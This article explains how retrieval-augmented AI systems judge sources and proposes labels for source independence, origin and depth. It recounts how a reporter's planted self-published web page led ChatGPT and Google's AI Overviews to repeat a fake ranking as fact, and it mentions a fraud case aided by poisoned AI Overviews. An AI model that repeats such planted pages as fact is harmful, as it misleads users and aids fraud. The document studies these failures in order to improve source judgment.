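# Teaching retrieval-augmented models to weigh source independence and depth

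## Why the origin of a cited source matters

A retrieval-augmented model is a language model that answers from documents found by a search, usually with citations. ChatGPT works this way when it searches the web, and so do AI Overviews, the generated summaries above Google's search results. Such systems take over the reader's job of working out who published a page, what stake they have in it, and whether several pages go back to one original.

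In February 2026, BBC technology reporter Thomas Germain showed how easily AI tools can be led to repeat a fabricated source. He published an article titled "The Best Tech Journalists at Eating Hot Dogs" on his personal website, which had little traffic. He ranked himself first, citing 7.5 hot dogs eaten at a South Dakota championship that does not exist, and filled the other places with invented reporters and real ones who had given permission. This took about 20 minutes, according to Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything*. Within 24 hours, Google and ChatGPT were repeating the ranking as fact, as Germain recounts in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*. Google's Gemini app and AI Overviews copied the text almost word for word.

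Anthropic's chatbot Claude did not repeat the claim. Futurism credited it with not being duped, while Gizmodo left open the possibility that Claude was just slower to pick up the page. The difference matters when testing such a system, because not repeating the claim is evidence of good judgment only if the model received the page. A tester can't determine that from the answers alone.

Germain said in On Point's *Is Google's new AI search killing the internet?*, a radio interview of 27 May 2026, that the false answer stood for weeks. Early on, the chatbots sometimes flagged the article as a possible joke. Germain then added a line saying that it was not satire, and for a while the answers presented the ranking as true. The new line had the same author as the rest of the page, so it gave no new reason to believe the page. Google's answer changed soon after Germain contacted the company. When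 the host of On Point entered the question during the broadcast, Google's reply described the whole thing as a deliberate hoax and cited Germain.

Google also changed its spam policy, which used to define spam as deceiving users or manipulating search systems "into ranking content highly". Schwartz's *Google confirms spam policies apply to AI Overviews and AI Mode* reports that on 15 May 2026 the company added attempts to manipulate generative AI responses. Google says offending sites may rank lower or disappear from results. *Google's AI Search Can Be Tricked by Fake Web Pages* (Ticong, 2026) notes that the company maintains the wording only clarifies rules it already enforced. Germain found someone else using the same trick on the day of the change. A corrected answer and a rule against manipulation are both useful, but neither is evidence that the model has become better at weighing unfamiliar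 pages.

Google and OpenAI both told Germain, in effect, that nobody asks who the best hot-dog-eating technology journalist is. They have a point, because if only one page on a topic exists, even an excellent ranking system has nothing better to offer. But people do ask about hair transplant clinics in Turkey and companies that sell gold retirement accounts, and Gizmodo describes AI results on both topics that were drawn from press releases for the firms they recommended. Manipulated results can also help people commit crimes. *Man Used Poisoned Google AI Overviews to Trick Women* (Dupré, 2026) reports on an Oregon man and a partner who allegedly took $1.3 million from dozens of women, with manipulated AI Overviews helping to pass him off as a professional football player.

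### From question to cited answer

Between the user's question and the cited answer lie several steps, and a builder can put source judgment into any of them.

The system begins by turning the question into search queries. OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT* gives the example of a biotech researcher who asks for the latest on cancer drugs that target CCR8. ChatGPT might send a search provider "CCR8 immunotherapy drug development 2025" and then, after reviewing the results, a narrower query such as "CHS-114 conference 2025". Google's version, called query fan-out, turns a question about a lawn full of weeds into several simultaneous searches, including one for herbicides and one for removing weeds without chemicals. The wording of the queries determines what kinds of pages can turn up. A search for a product's name and its advertised benefits will mostly find the maker's own pages. If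 the system also searches for recalls, lawsuits or laboratory tests, it may find pages from other parties.

A search engine then matches the queries against its index, the stored collection of pages it has already visited. The operator has already removed pages it regards as spam. Publishers also influence what can appear, because a website is eligible for ChatGPT's results only if it lets OpenAI's crawler in. A newspaper that refuses will be missing, while a company with something to sell has a strong incentive to allow the crawler.

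Search tools then rank the candidate pages. Most systems deal with reliability at this stage. OpenAI says only that its ranking uses "multiple factors" meant to surface relevant and reliable information. Google states that it holds sources to a higher standard on questions of health and money. When a topic is obscure, ranking by relevance can favor an unreliable page. Hardly anyone had ever searched for hot-dog-eating journalists, so a page written to match that question exactly had almost no competition.

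The system now copies text from the top pages into the prompt, the input that the model reads, together with the question and the operator's instructions. The model has only this prompt and what it learned in training to work from. It can weigh a byline, a "sponsored" notice or a credit to a news agency only if the copied text includes them, and often it may not. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, prepared web pages for an audit with a standard tool that keeps the article body and discards headers, footers and menus. This suited their purpose of comparing sentences, but a system that cleans its pages the same way may discard the line naming the site's owner. A builder can also add information to the prompt, such as a note that three of the documents carry the same agency story.

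Finally, the model writes the answer and attaches citations. Even with a poor set of documents, it can state the claim as fact, attribute it to its source, leave it out, or tell the user that it found only one source. For example, "Germain's own website ranks him first" would have been a true answer to the hot dog question.

### Four questions about a source

People often speak of a "good source" as if that were one property. At least four are involved, and they come apart in practice.

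Credibility is how likely a source is to be right. A national weather service's record of yesterday's rainfall is highly credible.

A source is independent of its subject when its publisher and author have no stake in the subject and did not take the content from it. For example, a critic who paid for dinner is independent of the restaurant. The restaurant's own account of its cooking is self-published material, which means that the author or subject issues it without an outside editor who could refuse it.

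Here, a report is one page or article that states a claim, and its origin is the person, measurement, document or investigation that its information comes from. Two reports are independent of each other if their information was gathered separately. Because independence is a relation between reports, it can't be judged from a single page. If two newspapers print the same agency dispatch about an earthquake, their reports share an origin, even if both newspapers are excellent and have no stake in the earthquake.

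Depth is how much information a source contains about the subject itself. A society column that lists someone among forty dinner guests lacks the depth of a biography of that person, however reliable the column is.

The table applies the four questions to some typical pages, most of them about an imaginary manufacturer of water pumps.

| Page | Credible? | Independent of the subject? | Independent of the other sources? | In depth? |
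|---|---|---|---|---|
| The maker's accurate, detailed page about its pump | Yes, on dimensions and flow rate | No | It is the origin of those figures | Yes |
| A trade magazine's reprint of the maker's press release | As good as the release | No | No, if the maker's page is also cited | Perhaps |
| A laboratory's own test of the pump | Yes, if the laboratory is competent | Yes, if the maker did not pay | Yes | Yes |
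| A newspaper article on flooding that names the pump once | Usually | Yes | Depends where the reporter got the name | No |
| Germain's hot dog ranking | No | No | It is the origin of the claim | Barely |

Despite the hot dog affair, a self-published page can be a good source. The pump maker's page may be the best source for the width of the inlet pipe, and a model that refused to use it would be over-discounting, which means doubting true claims because their source is single, small or self-published. The same page is very weak evidence that the pump is the most reliable on the market. How far to trust a page therefore depends on the claim, and a fixed score for each website will get some of these cases wrong. Encyclopedia editors and fact-checkers have working rules for such cases.

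Scores for whole websites have another weakness. Google generally presumes that a page matches the quality of the other pages on its domain, and people exploit that presumption. One example in its spam policy is an educational site that hosts sponsored reviews of payday loans, written by a third party who distributes the same page to other sites. Although the host has a good reputation, the page is not independent of its sponsor or of the copies on other sites.

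Depth can also mislead, as ProPublica's *How Google and AI Nearly Made a Seasoned Reporter Spiral* (2026) shows. Reporters investigating a Texas businessman found a website for a company he had incorporated, Brownsville Energy Storage Terminals. The site included executive biographies and claimed that the firm had more than 850 employees and 28 million barrels of storage across six hubs. Google's AI Overview described the company as real and as the winner of an award that appeared on its website. When the reporters called the phone numbers, they were dead, and other listings gave the Texas numbers to a baklava caterer, a taxi service and a doctor's office. The domain was a few months old and led back to a service that builds websites with AI for $2.99 a month, and the page's code still contained the builder's placeholder message. The company exists as a legal entity, but nearly everything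 on the site appears to be fiction, and nobody has established who put it up. A lawyer for the businessman's refinery company denied any connection with it.

ProPublica also printed Google's reply that there may be no high-quality information to match uncommon search terms. That explains why the page ranked well, but not why the summary presented the page's contents as established fact. The reporters' checks required no special access. The site's origin gave it away, not its text, which was fluent and specific.

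### When a correct citation misleads

Researchers who test cited answers usually begin with citation support, which means whether the cited page states what the answer attributes to it. Xu and colleagues sent 55,393 trending queries to Google over 40 days in March and April 2026, broke the resulting AI Overviews into 98,020 claims, and compared each claim with its cited pages. They found that 11.0 percent of the claims were unsupported. The cited page conflicted with the answer for 4.1 percent of all claims, and the text they could retrieve did not address the point for another 7.0 percent (these two figures don't add up to exactly 11.0 because of rounding).

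The same audit found that the domains AI Overviews cited had higher credibility ratings, on average, than the ordinary first-page results beside them, but that a source's quality was largely unrelated to whether the answer represented it faithfully. Citing better sources would therefore not stop answers from misrepresenting them. Faithful quotation also doesn't make a bad source reliable, because faithfulness concerns only whether the answer matches the source. The hot dog answer would have received full marks on a test of citation support, since Gemini reproduced the page nearly verbatim.

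A link under a sentence looks like evidence that somebody checked it. Germain told Scientific American that readers who reached his site from a list of search results could at least consider that he might be biased. Readers of a summary don't get that chance unless they follow the link, and fewer do. Xu and colleagues cite a randomized field experiment by Agarwal and Sen in which AI Overviews cut clicks on ordinary results by 38 percent. OpenAI advises users to open a cited source and check that it supports the answer. That is good advice for checking support, but a user who followed it on the hot dog page would have found every word confirmed.

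### Five citations, one origin

Google's *Find information in faster & easier ways with AI Overviews* tells users to check important information in more than one place. Checking several places helps only if they got their information separately.

Suppose a claim starts at even odds, and suppose a reporter who looks into such claims is four times as likely to print one that is true as one that is false. A single report then raises the odds to 4 to 1, a probability of 80 percent. Five reporters who each looked into it separately multiply the odds by four five times over:

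4 × 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 1,024

If a claim starts at even odds and five independent pages support it, each with an 80 percent chance of being right, the odds that it is true are 1,024 to 1, or about 99.9 percent. If the other four pages copied the first without checking, the probability is still 80 percent. A model that counts all five pages as independent evidence would then be almost certain of a claim that has a one in five chance of being false.

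The factor of four matters as much as the number of sources. Someone who wants to be the champion will publish a page announcing it whether or not it is true, so the factor for Germain's page is close to one, and any number of copies barely changes the odds. A stake in the subject weakens each piece of evidence, while copying reduces the number of independent pieces. Detail used to raise the factor somewhat because an elaborate fake took effort, but it raises the factor less now that someone can produce one for $2.99 a month.

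Real cases are more complicated than the arithmetic. An outlet that phones a witness before reprinting a story adds some evidence of its own, so its report should count for more than a copy but less than a separate investigation. Reporters who never read each other's work may still make the same mistake for the same reason.

A chatbot may also treat a page as support for a claim that the page denies. Katie Notopoulos, a reporter at Business Insider, tried to take Germain's title with a rival article about a later contest, but the chatbot kept naming Germain. Germain told Scientific American he guessed that the chatbot still favoured his claim because it appeared on more pages by then, including other people's blog posts and his own BBC article, which repeated the ranking while explaining that it was false.

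ChatGPT did eventually describe the sourcing correctly. When Gizmodo pressed it for real data, it answered that the information "mainly stems from a single misleading or humorous source" that others had circulated, and it linked to Germain's post and several follow-ups. By then, articles explaining the hoax were online, but on the day after Germain published, the page was the only source available.

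## Turning professional rules about sources into labels

Before a model can be taught to tell a press release from an investigation, someone has to define the difference clearly enough that two people reading the same page will usually give the same answer. The answer they record, such as "the company supplied this text", is a label. Builders can base the questions on the working rules about sources that Wikipedia's editors, reporters, fact-checkers and medical reviewers already have. But each group made its rules for its own purpose, and different groups' rules sometimes lead to opposite verdicts on the same page.

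### How Wikipedia's editors judge independence and depth

Wikipedia's volunteers have to agree with strangers on which articles to keep, so they have written their rules in unusual detail. Under the notability guideline, editors presume that a topic merits its own article if it has received "significant coverage in reliable sources that are independent of the subject". Coverage is significant when it addresses the topic directly and in detail, even if the topic isn't the source's main subject. Anything produced by the subject or its affiliates doesn't count as independent, including advertising, press releases, autobiographies and the subject's own website. Editors also look for secondary sources, whose authors analyze or summarize events from some distance instead of recording their own part in them.

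The guideline gives an example of each extreme of depth. Robert Sobel's book-length history of IBM plainly covers the company in depth. Martin Walker's 1992 newspaper article about Bill Clinton plainly makes only a trivial mention of Three Blind Mice, a jazz band Clinton belonged to in high school. Because an article can cover Clinton in depth and barely mention the band, a depth label has to name the subject as well as the page. Walker's sentence is still adequate evidence that Clinton was in the band, since depth matters much less when a model needs a single fact than when it has to assess the band.

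Most pages cover their subject in more than a sentence but less than a book. In these cases, editors have "widely differing interpretations" of how much detail is enough, according to Wikipedia's page *What is significant coverage?* Some use 100 words as a rough minimum. A program can apply that test instantly, but a publicist can easily write enough words to pass it. Labelers could instead write down what a reader would learn about the subject from the page alone. This takes longer, but a second person can check what they wrote.

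The notability guideline also covers sources that share an origin. If several newspapers publish the same story with small changes or different headlines, editors count it as one work. Separately written articles may also count as one if their authors merely restated the same sources. Editors usually treat several publications by one author or organization as a single source.

For companies, editors apply a stricter guideline, *Notability (organizations and companies)*, which divides independence into two parts. The author must be independent, which rules out employees, owners, investors, suppliers, customers, competitors and anyone else with something to gain or lose. The content must also be independent, which means the article needs original opinion, analysis, investigation or fact-checking from someone unconnected with the company. If an unrelated newspaper prints a story that the company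 wrote, the author may pass but the content fails. Labelers should record the two parts separately because each needs different evidence. To judge the author, they need to know who owns the site and who wrote the article. To judge the content, they need the text of the company's own announcements.

The stricter guideline also lists kinds of coverage that editors treat as trivial no matter which newspaper publishes them. These include lists of branches, notices of quarterly results, product launches, appointments, investment rounds, "fastest growing company" rankings, and quotations from an employee in a story about something else. An article on an investment round can run to several hundred words and still be trivial, which is another reason not to rely on length.

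Wikipedia's notability quiz, in *Introduction to editing with VisualEditor*, could be used almost unchanged as a set of labels. It lists four sources about an invented company, Acme Inc., and marks whether each is significant, independent, reliable and secondary. A New York Times article that mentions Acme in one sentence meets every criterion except significance. A long profile by an outside contributor to Forbes.com is significant and secondary, but editors regard most such posts as sponsored or based on marketing materials. A technology enthusiast's review is significant and secondary, but self-published and possibly sponsored. A competitor's court filing against Acme is significant and reliable as a record of the legal action, but it is a primary source written by an interested party.

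All four sources fail, because each one has to pass every test on its own. The independence of the Times article doesn't make up for the Forbes profile's lack of it. If a builder added up points across pages instead, enough passing mentions and press releases would outscore one real investigation.

### When a self-published page is good enough

Wikipedia's verifiability policy largely rejects self-published material on the grounds that anyone can create a website or claim to be an expert. In the April 2024 version, this category includes personal websites, blogs, social media posts, patents and content farms, and a note adds press releases and company websites. Editors make an exception for established experts whose work in the field has already appeared in reliable, independent publications, but never for claims about other living people.

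Editors may also cite a self-published page for information about its author, even if the author is not an expert, under five conditions. The material must not be unduly self-serving or exceptional. It must not make claims about third parties, or about events not directly related to the source. Its authenticity must not be in reasonable doubt, and the Wikipedia article must not rest mainly on such sources.

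These conditions would have excluded the hot dog ranking. Germain's page was authentic, since it was on his own website, but its claim that he was the best in the world was self-serving, and it also made claims about other reporters. A model could have noticed both problems from the page alone, without knowing whether the South Dakota championship existed. It could still have accepted the same website as a source for Germain's job title.

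Labelers should record self-publication and independence separately. Wikipedia's page on independent sources lists self-publication as one of three separate characteristics to identify. A customer's blog post about a pump may be self-published and still independent of the manufacturer, while an authorized company history from a respected publishing house is neither self-published nor independent. If the label sheet has one box for both properties, a model trained on it will probably learn to distrust the customer's post and trust the authorized history.

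### Second sources, wire copy and press releases

Reporters often describe their standard as the two-source rule, under which they don't print a disputed or damaging claim until two sources have confirmed it. Newsrooms vary in how strictly they apply it. Bernstein and Woodward describe a well-known version in *All the President's Men* (1974), their account of reporting on the Watergate scandal for the Washington Post. The paper had an unwritten rule that it wouldn't use an allegation of probable criminal activity unless two sources confirmed it.

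The rule didn't prevent a famous mistake. In October 1972 the two reporters wrote that Hugh Sloan, the former treasurer of Nixon's campaign, had told a grand jury that White House chief of staff H. R. Haldeman controlled a secret fund. They believed several sources had confirmed the story. Haldeman did control the fund, but Sloan had not told the grand jury so, because nobody there had asked. The sources had confirmed only Haldeman's control of the fund, not Sloan's testimony. Labeling the sentence as one claim would repeat the error.

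A second source also adds little if it got its information from the first. On 8 September 2002 the New York Times, citing officials in the Bush administration, reported that Iraq had tried to buy aluminum tubes for enriching uranium. Vice President Dick Cheney pointed to the article on television that same morning. Viewers had now heard the claim from a leading newspaper and the vice president, but in both cases it came from the administration. American investigators concluded after the invasion that the tubes were for rockets.

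Wikipedia's editors try to prevent a similar loop by not citing sites that copy Wikipedia or publications that rely on it. Under Wikipedia's verifiability policy, they should find the sources behind the Wikipedia article and use those directly. The same rule works well for labelers. When a page gives the source of a claim, the labeler should record that source and, if possible, open it.

Wire copy is the most common case. News agencies such as Reuters and the Associated Press sell their reports to other outlets, which often print them with few changes. An editor may reasonably publish a story based on one trusted agency's report, and the BBC's editorial guidelines allow its journalists to rely on reputable agencies. But that is a judgment about the agency's credibility, and the reprints still share one origin. Labelers should look for the agency's credit and, if there isn't one, compare the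 wording of the articles, which software can partly do for them.

Press releases call for more suspicion because the writer has a stake. *Churnalism*, an opinion essay by Northamerica1000 and other Wikipedia editors, recounts an extreme case. In 2016 the company Thunder Energies announced that it had detected "Invisible Terrestrial Entities" with a special telescope. A trade publication, News of Science, ran the announcement as news. Almost identical text appeared elsewhere in the business press, and CNN Money and Yahoo Finance reprinted the release verbatim. The editors considered it implausible that so many outlets had checked the story and arrived at nearly the same words.

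The essay offers two quick tests, checking whether a staff writer signed the article and searching for its title to see how many sites carry it. The telescope story shows that the byline test is weak, because the News of Science version had a byline crediting an unnamed "News Reporter-Staff News Editor". Searching for copies worked much better.

Overlap with a press release does not always count against an article, however. Companies put the facts most likely to interest reporters into their releases, so a reporter who did independent work may well mention the same facts. Reporters also have an ethical duty to ask a company for its response. Northamerica1000 points out that the Wall Street Journal's exposé of Theranos, the blood-testing company, quoted the company and its employees repeatedly. A labeler who marked down every article with a company quotation would penalize some of the best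 business reporting. It is more useful to check what the article contains that the company did not supply.

### Leaving the page to judge it

Fact-checkers often learn more about a website by looking at other sites than by reading the site itself. Wineburg and McGrew call this lateral reading, because the reader opens new browser tabs beside the original page. In *Lateral Reading and the Nature of Expertise* (2019), they watched 45 people evaluate live websites: 10 professional fact-checkers, 10 historians with doctorates and 25 Stanford undergraduates. The participants thought aloud, so the researchers could follow how they reached each verdict.

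In one task, 10 fact-checkers, 10 historians and 25 students compared two web articles on bullying. One was from the American Academy of Pediatrics, the main professional body for children's doctors in the United States. The other was from the American College of Pediatricians, a much smaller group that had split from the academy over adoption by same-sex couples. Both sites looked professional, and the smaller group's name sounds like that of a main professional body. All the fact-checkers judged the academy's page more reliable, but only 5 historians and 5 students did. Most of the students preferred the smaller group's page.

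The fact-checkers soon left the page and looked up the organizations. Many of the others stayed on the page and weighed things the publisher controlled, such as the layout, references and official-sounding name. Another task involved minimumwage.com, a site that presented research on wages and had ties to a public relations firm with clients in the restaurant industry. A reader would have struggled to discover those ties without searching elsewhere.

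With only 45 participants and a few tasks, these percentages may not carry over to other people or websites. The fact-checkers were also doing something close to their daily work. Still, the comparison shows a practical problem in preparing training data. Labelers who see only the model's input are in the position of the students who never left the page. If they can search, their labels will be better, but some will depend on facts missing from that input. A model trained on those labels might learn to guess from tone or layout. Labelers should record where they found the deciding fact, so that the builder can add it to the input or drop the example.

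### Several papers about one study

Plain text comparison may miss the copying problem that medical reviewers face. A research team can publish the same trial as a conference abstract, a main paper and a follow-up, with different wording and listed authors. The *Cochrane Handbook for Systematic Reviews of Interventions*, the manual of an international network that reviews medical evidence, therefore has reviewers link all reports of one study and count the study once. Reviewers match reports by comparing trial registration numbers, authors, locations, treatments, dates, and the number and characteristics of the patients. They keep the additional reports, which may contain details that the main paper leaves out.

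In *Impact of covert duplicate publication on meta-analysis* (1997), Tramèr and colleagues examined trials of ondansetron, a drug against nausea after surgery. They found that 17 percent of the full reports and 28 percent of the patient data were duplicates, and that trials with more favorable results were more likely to appear twice. A meta-analysis, which combines the results of several trials, overestimated the drug's effect by 23 percent when it included the duplicates.

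Double counting shifted the estimate here because people copied favorable results more often. If they had copied reports at random, it would mostly have made a reviewer too confident. Company announcements presumably have the same bias, since a company has more reason to publicize a flattering test than a bad one. Researchers have begun to test whether language models also count reports of the same trial as separate evidence.

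Cochrane's rule also provides a good format for labels. A labeler gives each origin an identifier and assigns pages to it, instead of marking each page "copy" or "original". The labels can then record that two newspaper articles share an origin even if they have no sentence in common, or that one article has different origins for different claims.

### What outlet ratings leave out

Rating every page by hand is expensive, so builders are tempted to use existing lists of outlets. Since 2018, Wikipedia's editors have kept a perennial sources list that records the results of their repeated arguments about particular publications. Its main categories are "generally reliable", "marginally reliable", "generally unreliable" and "deprecated", the last meaning that editors should almost never cite the source. The company NewsGuard employs journalists to score news sites out of 100 using nine criteria.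 Media Bias/Fact Check places outlets on a scale from left to right and separately rates how factual their reporting is.

These ratings contain information about credibility. A publication with a record of inventing stories deserves less trust when it publishes another surprising one, and a model can't learn that record from a single article. Problems start when a builder uses the rating to answer other questions.

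Even the people who rate outlets often find a single rating per outlet too coarse. Wikipedia's editors divide the technology site CNET into three periods: generally reliable before October 2020, no consensus for the two years after its sale to Red Ventures, and generally unreliable from November 2022, when it began publishing AI-generated articles. They rate the New York Post higher on entertainment than on other subjects. They rate the Anti-Defamation League's database of hate symbols by kind of claim, which a single score for the website could not express. They treat it as reliable for the existence of a symbol and straightforward facts about it, but not for more complex details such as its history.

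NewsGuard's points have a similar limitation. A site earns 22 of the 100 points for not repeatedly publishing false content, and others for practices such as correcting errors, labeling advertising and disclosing who owns it. In theory, a site that failed only the test for false content would score 78, while one that published nothing false but failed the tests for correcting errors and avoiding deceptive headlines would score 77.5. A model that receives only the totals would get almost the same number for both sites.

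An outlet rating also can't show whether a particular article is a reprinted press release, an agency dispatch or a passing mention. Political bias ratings don't help much, because a newspaper's political leaning doesn't show whether it has a stake in a pump manufacturer it covers. Raters have never looked at most of the web, including many specialist blogs, local organizations and small companies. Treating unrated sources as unreliable would make the system discount many of them too heavily from the start.

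### Labels for pairs of claims and pages

The rules conflict partly because they were written for different purposes. Wikipedia's notability guideline is for deciding whether a topic should have an article, and by its own terms it does not govern the article's content. Under it, even a technical manual with no promotional content is no evidence of notability, because the manual doesn't show how much attention the outside world has paid to the topic. But a mechanic looking up the torque for a bolt would rightly prefer the manual to a newspaper profile.

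Acme's court case is another example. Editors reject the competitor's filing as evidence that Acme deserves an article, but a reporter who wants to know exactly what the competitor alleged should read the filing first. Both are right, so labeling the filing only as a "bad source" would be wrong for the reporter's question.

Wikipedia and Cochrane also differ on how to count works that share an author. Wikipedia's editors usually count two publications by the same person as one source, since they want more than one point of view, while Cochrane reviewers count two trials by the same team as two studies, since each produced its own data. Cochrane's method is better at identifying the origins of a claim about measurements, but a team can make the same error in both trials. The label sheet can give the trials different origins and note that they share authors.

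The two-source rule works poorly for facts that have only one original source. A census bureau counts a town's population once, and a second newspaper repeating the number adds no evidence. Waiting for a separate count would mean never reporting the number. Wikipedia's verifiability policy has a more flexible rule that exceptional claims require multiple high-quality sources. The amount of confirmation to demand then depends on how surprising the claim is and who would benefit if people believed it.

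Each label should apply to a page paired with a specific claim or subject. A company's site is a poor source for the merits of its product but usually a good one for the company's address, so the labeler needs to see the claim before judging the page. A basic labeling sheet records independence and origin for each claim-page pair, and depth for each subject-page pair.

The number of separate origins for a claim is then the number of different identifiers in the origin column, counting only pages that support the claim. This takes more work than rating websites because a page with twenty claims may need twenty origin labels, though a labeler can limit the job to claims that matter for the question.

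The word "source" causes mistakes here. Wikipedia's editors use it for the work, its creator, the publication and the publisher, all of which can affect reliability. For example, the Forbes profile of Acme appeared in a well-known publication, but its writer is not on the Forbes staff. The labeler should write down which of the four the judgment rests on.

### Subjects that the established press ignores

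A serious objection to all of these rules is that they carry over imbalances in press coverage. Newspapers and publishers have written more about some people, countries and professions than others, so a rule that demands independent, in-depth coverage favors those subjects. In May 2018 a Wikipedia reviewer declined a draft article about the physicist Donna Strickland, who shared the Nobel Prize in Physics that October, because its references didn't show that she qualified for an article.

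People can also apply a neutral rule unevenly. Tripodi found in *Ms. Categorized* (2021) that Wikipedia editors were more likely to nominate biographies of women than biographies of men for deletion as non-notable, even when the women met the site's criteria. If builders use such decisions as training labels, a model may learn the editors' errors along with their rules.

Defenders of the rules reply that many supposedly missing sources exist, and that searchers haven't looked hard enough. Wikipedia's notability guideline allows sources that are offline and in any language, and editors should consider sources that nobody has cited yet. Under the verifiability policy, they shouldn't reject a source because it is expensive or hard to obtain. This reply has some force for a human editor with access to a library, but less for a model whose search index contains few regional newspapers and no printed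 archives, unless the builder extends the search.

Another reply is that relaxing the rules would mostly help people with something to sell. A neglected scientist and a fraudulent company can both lack independent coverage, and the company is likely to put more effort into its website. The notability guideline is openly conservative, describing Wikipedia as "a lagging indicator" that recognizes a topic only after the outside world has done so. An encyclopedia can wait for that recognition, but a person asking a chatbot about a small clinic or a village charity usually wants an answer now.

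The policy's caution about self-published experts is based on the assumption that if their information is worth including, "someone else will probably have published it" in an independent source. That assumption fails for a subject that the press ignores. The exception for established experts may not help either, since it requires earlier work in independent publications.

Labels can avoid part of the problem because they don't have to be a yes or no, as a decision to delete an article does. The label "One origin, the charity itself" describes the evidence without calling the charity unimportant or dishonest, so the model can give the information and attribute it. This works only if the builder keeps "no independent source found" separate from "independent sources contradict this". If the scoring sheet gives both the same low score, the model will learn to doubt small organizations for being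 small.

### A label sheet for six pages

Suppose a user asks whether the P40, a pump made by the imaginary manufacturer Tarnbeck, saves electricity, and a search returns six pages. The claim to label is "the P40 uses 30 percent less electricity than comparable pumps". Depth is scored by each page's coverage of the P40, with 0 for a passing mention, 1 for a short treatment and 2 for a detailed one.

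| Page | Independent of Tarnbeck? | Origin of the figure | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Tarnbeck's product page | No. The company publishes it. | A. It cites Tarnbeck's own test. | 2. It gives full specifications and test conditions. |
| 2. A trade magazine article with a staff byline | No. The magazine has no stake, but most sentences match a Tarnbeck press release. | A. The release reports Tarnbeck's test. | 1. The whole article is about the P40, but it is short. |
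| 3. A regional newspaper's profile of Tarnbeck, based on a factory visit and interviews with former employees | **Hard case.** No for this claim. The reporter investigated the company but took the figure from it. | A. The article attributes the figure to Tarnbeck. | 1. The profile is long, but only a few paragraphs concern the P40. |
| 4. An agricultural college's test of five pumps, which found that the P40 used 19 percent less than the average of the others | **Hard case.** Partly. The college ran the test, but Tarnbeck lent it the pump. | B. The college made its own measurements. | 2. It describes the P40's performance at several flow rates. |
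| 5. A national newspaper's article on a flood, which mentions that the P40 needs "about a third less power" | **Hard case.** Unknown. The newspaper has no stake but gives no source for the figure. | Unknown, possibly A. | 0. One sentence mentions the pump. |
| 6. A retired pump engineer's blog, which reports 28 percent less electricity than the author's old pump used | **Hard case.** Probably yes. The engineer shows a receipt and has no known ties to Tarnbeck. | C. The engineer metered both pumps for a month each. | 2. The post includes the readings and the method. |

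Pages 1, 2 and 3 share an origin, so together they show only that Tarnbeck reports a saving of 30 percent. A labeler may be reluctant to give the regional newspaper a "no" because it sent a reporter to the factory, but nobody at the newspaper measured the pump. The reporter's interviews are independent evidence about working conditions at the factory, so a claim on that subject would get a different label.

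A model may count page 5 as another source because a national newspaper states the figure there without attributing it to the company. "About a third" is close enough to 30 percent that the reporter may have rounded Tarnbeck's figure, but a fire crew could also have provided it. The labeler should mark the origin as unknown, and the page should not add to the source count unless someone finds out where the figure came from.

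The college's test is the best evidence about comparable pumps, although Tarnbeck could have lent an unusually good unit. If the college had bought the pump from a shop without telling the company, the label would change from "partly" to "yes". The engineer's blog is weaker evidence about comparable pumps because the old pump may have been worn out. This affects whether the page supports the claim, not how independent it is, so the labeler should not lower its independence score for this reason. Someone would also have to check that the engineer worked with pumps before applying Wikipedia's exception for experts, which also requires earlier independent publications in the field.

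Across the six pages, the exact claim has one known origin, the manufacturer. A good answer would tell the user that Tarnbeck reports a 30 percent saving, while an agricultural college measured 19 percent with a pump the company had lent it. It could add the engineer's result and explain how the comparison differs. Throwing out the blog because it is self-published would discard one of only two known measurements from outside the company.

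If the user asks for the address of Tarnbeck's head office instead, the labels change. Page 1 is still not independent, but an ordinary address on an authentic company site meets Wikipedia's conditions for claims about oneself, so the model can cite it without a second source. Page 3 now has its own origin if the reporter went to the building and saw the company there. The college's measurements, though careful, don't help answer this question.

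## What citation benchmarks measure

Citation benchmarks put the same questions to many systems and score their cited answers in the same way. Most published ones score citation support, so a model that could fill in the Tarnbeck label sheet perfectly would score little better on them for it. A newer group grades the cited pages themselves.

### Citation precision and recall

To score citation support, a tester splits the answer into claims, usually one per sentence, and pairs each claim with the pages cited for it. The tester then checks for entailment. A page entails a claim if anyone who accepts the page must also accept the claim. People can judge this by hand, but a benchmark with thousands of claims needs a program.

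The judgments produce two numbers. Citation recall is the share of claims that their citations support, and a claim that needs a citation but has none counts as unsupported. Citation precision is the share of citations that really do help to support their claim. Suppose a model gives this answer about the P40 pump:

| Claim | Cited pages | Supported? |
|---|---|---|
| The P40 uses 30 percent less electricity than comparable pumps. | Tarnbeck's product page, trade magazine article | Yes, by each page |
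| An agricultural college measured a saving of 19 percent. | The college's test | Yes |
| The P40 is the country's best-selling pump. | Newspaper article on a flood | No |
| Tarnbeck lent the college its pump. | None | No |

Two of the four claims have support, so recall is 50 percent. Three of the four citations are good, so precision is 75 percent. Researchers often combine the two into a single score called F1, which stays low if either number is low:

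F1 = 2 × 0.75 × 0.50 / (0.75 + 0.50) = 0.60

If the model adds two more reprints of Tarnbeck's press release to the first claim, five of its six citations count as good, because each reprint states the 30 percent figure. Precision rises to 83 percent and F1 to 0.625, although the answer contains no new evidence. If the model instead dropped the trade magazine because it only repeats the company, precision would fall to 67 percent.

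### From ALCE to research agents

The two measures became standard through ALCE. *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (Gao, Yen and colleagues, 2023) introduced it as the first automatic benchmark for text with citations. Its three question sets include open-ended questions that call for an explanation a five-year-old could follow. ALCE tests entailment with TRUE, an 11-billion-parameter model (*Learning Fine-Grained Grounded Citations for Attributed Large Language Models*, 2024). A citation for a supported claim fails to earn a point only if the page can't support the claim alone and the other citations are enough without it. A verbatim copy of a source that supports the claim alone therefore always earns the point. The survey *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (2025) found that 12 studies had adopted the whole framework by August 2025, more than had adopted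 any other.

Later benchmarks mostly keep the two measures but use a large language model as the judge. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) gives an uncited sentence zero for recall if the judge decides that it needs a citation. For precision, the judge accepts a passage that supports some key points of the sentence citing it, which is a looser standard than entailment. "Citation precision" can therefore refer to different measures in different benchmarks.

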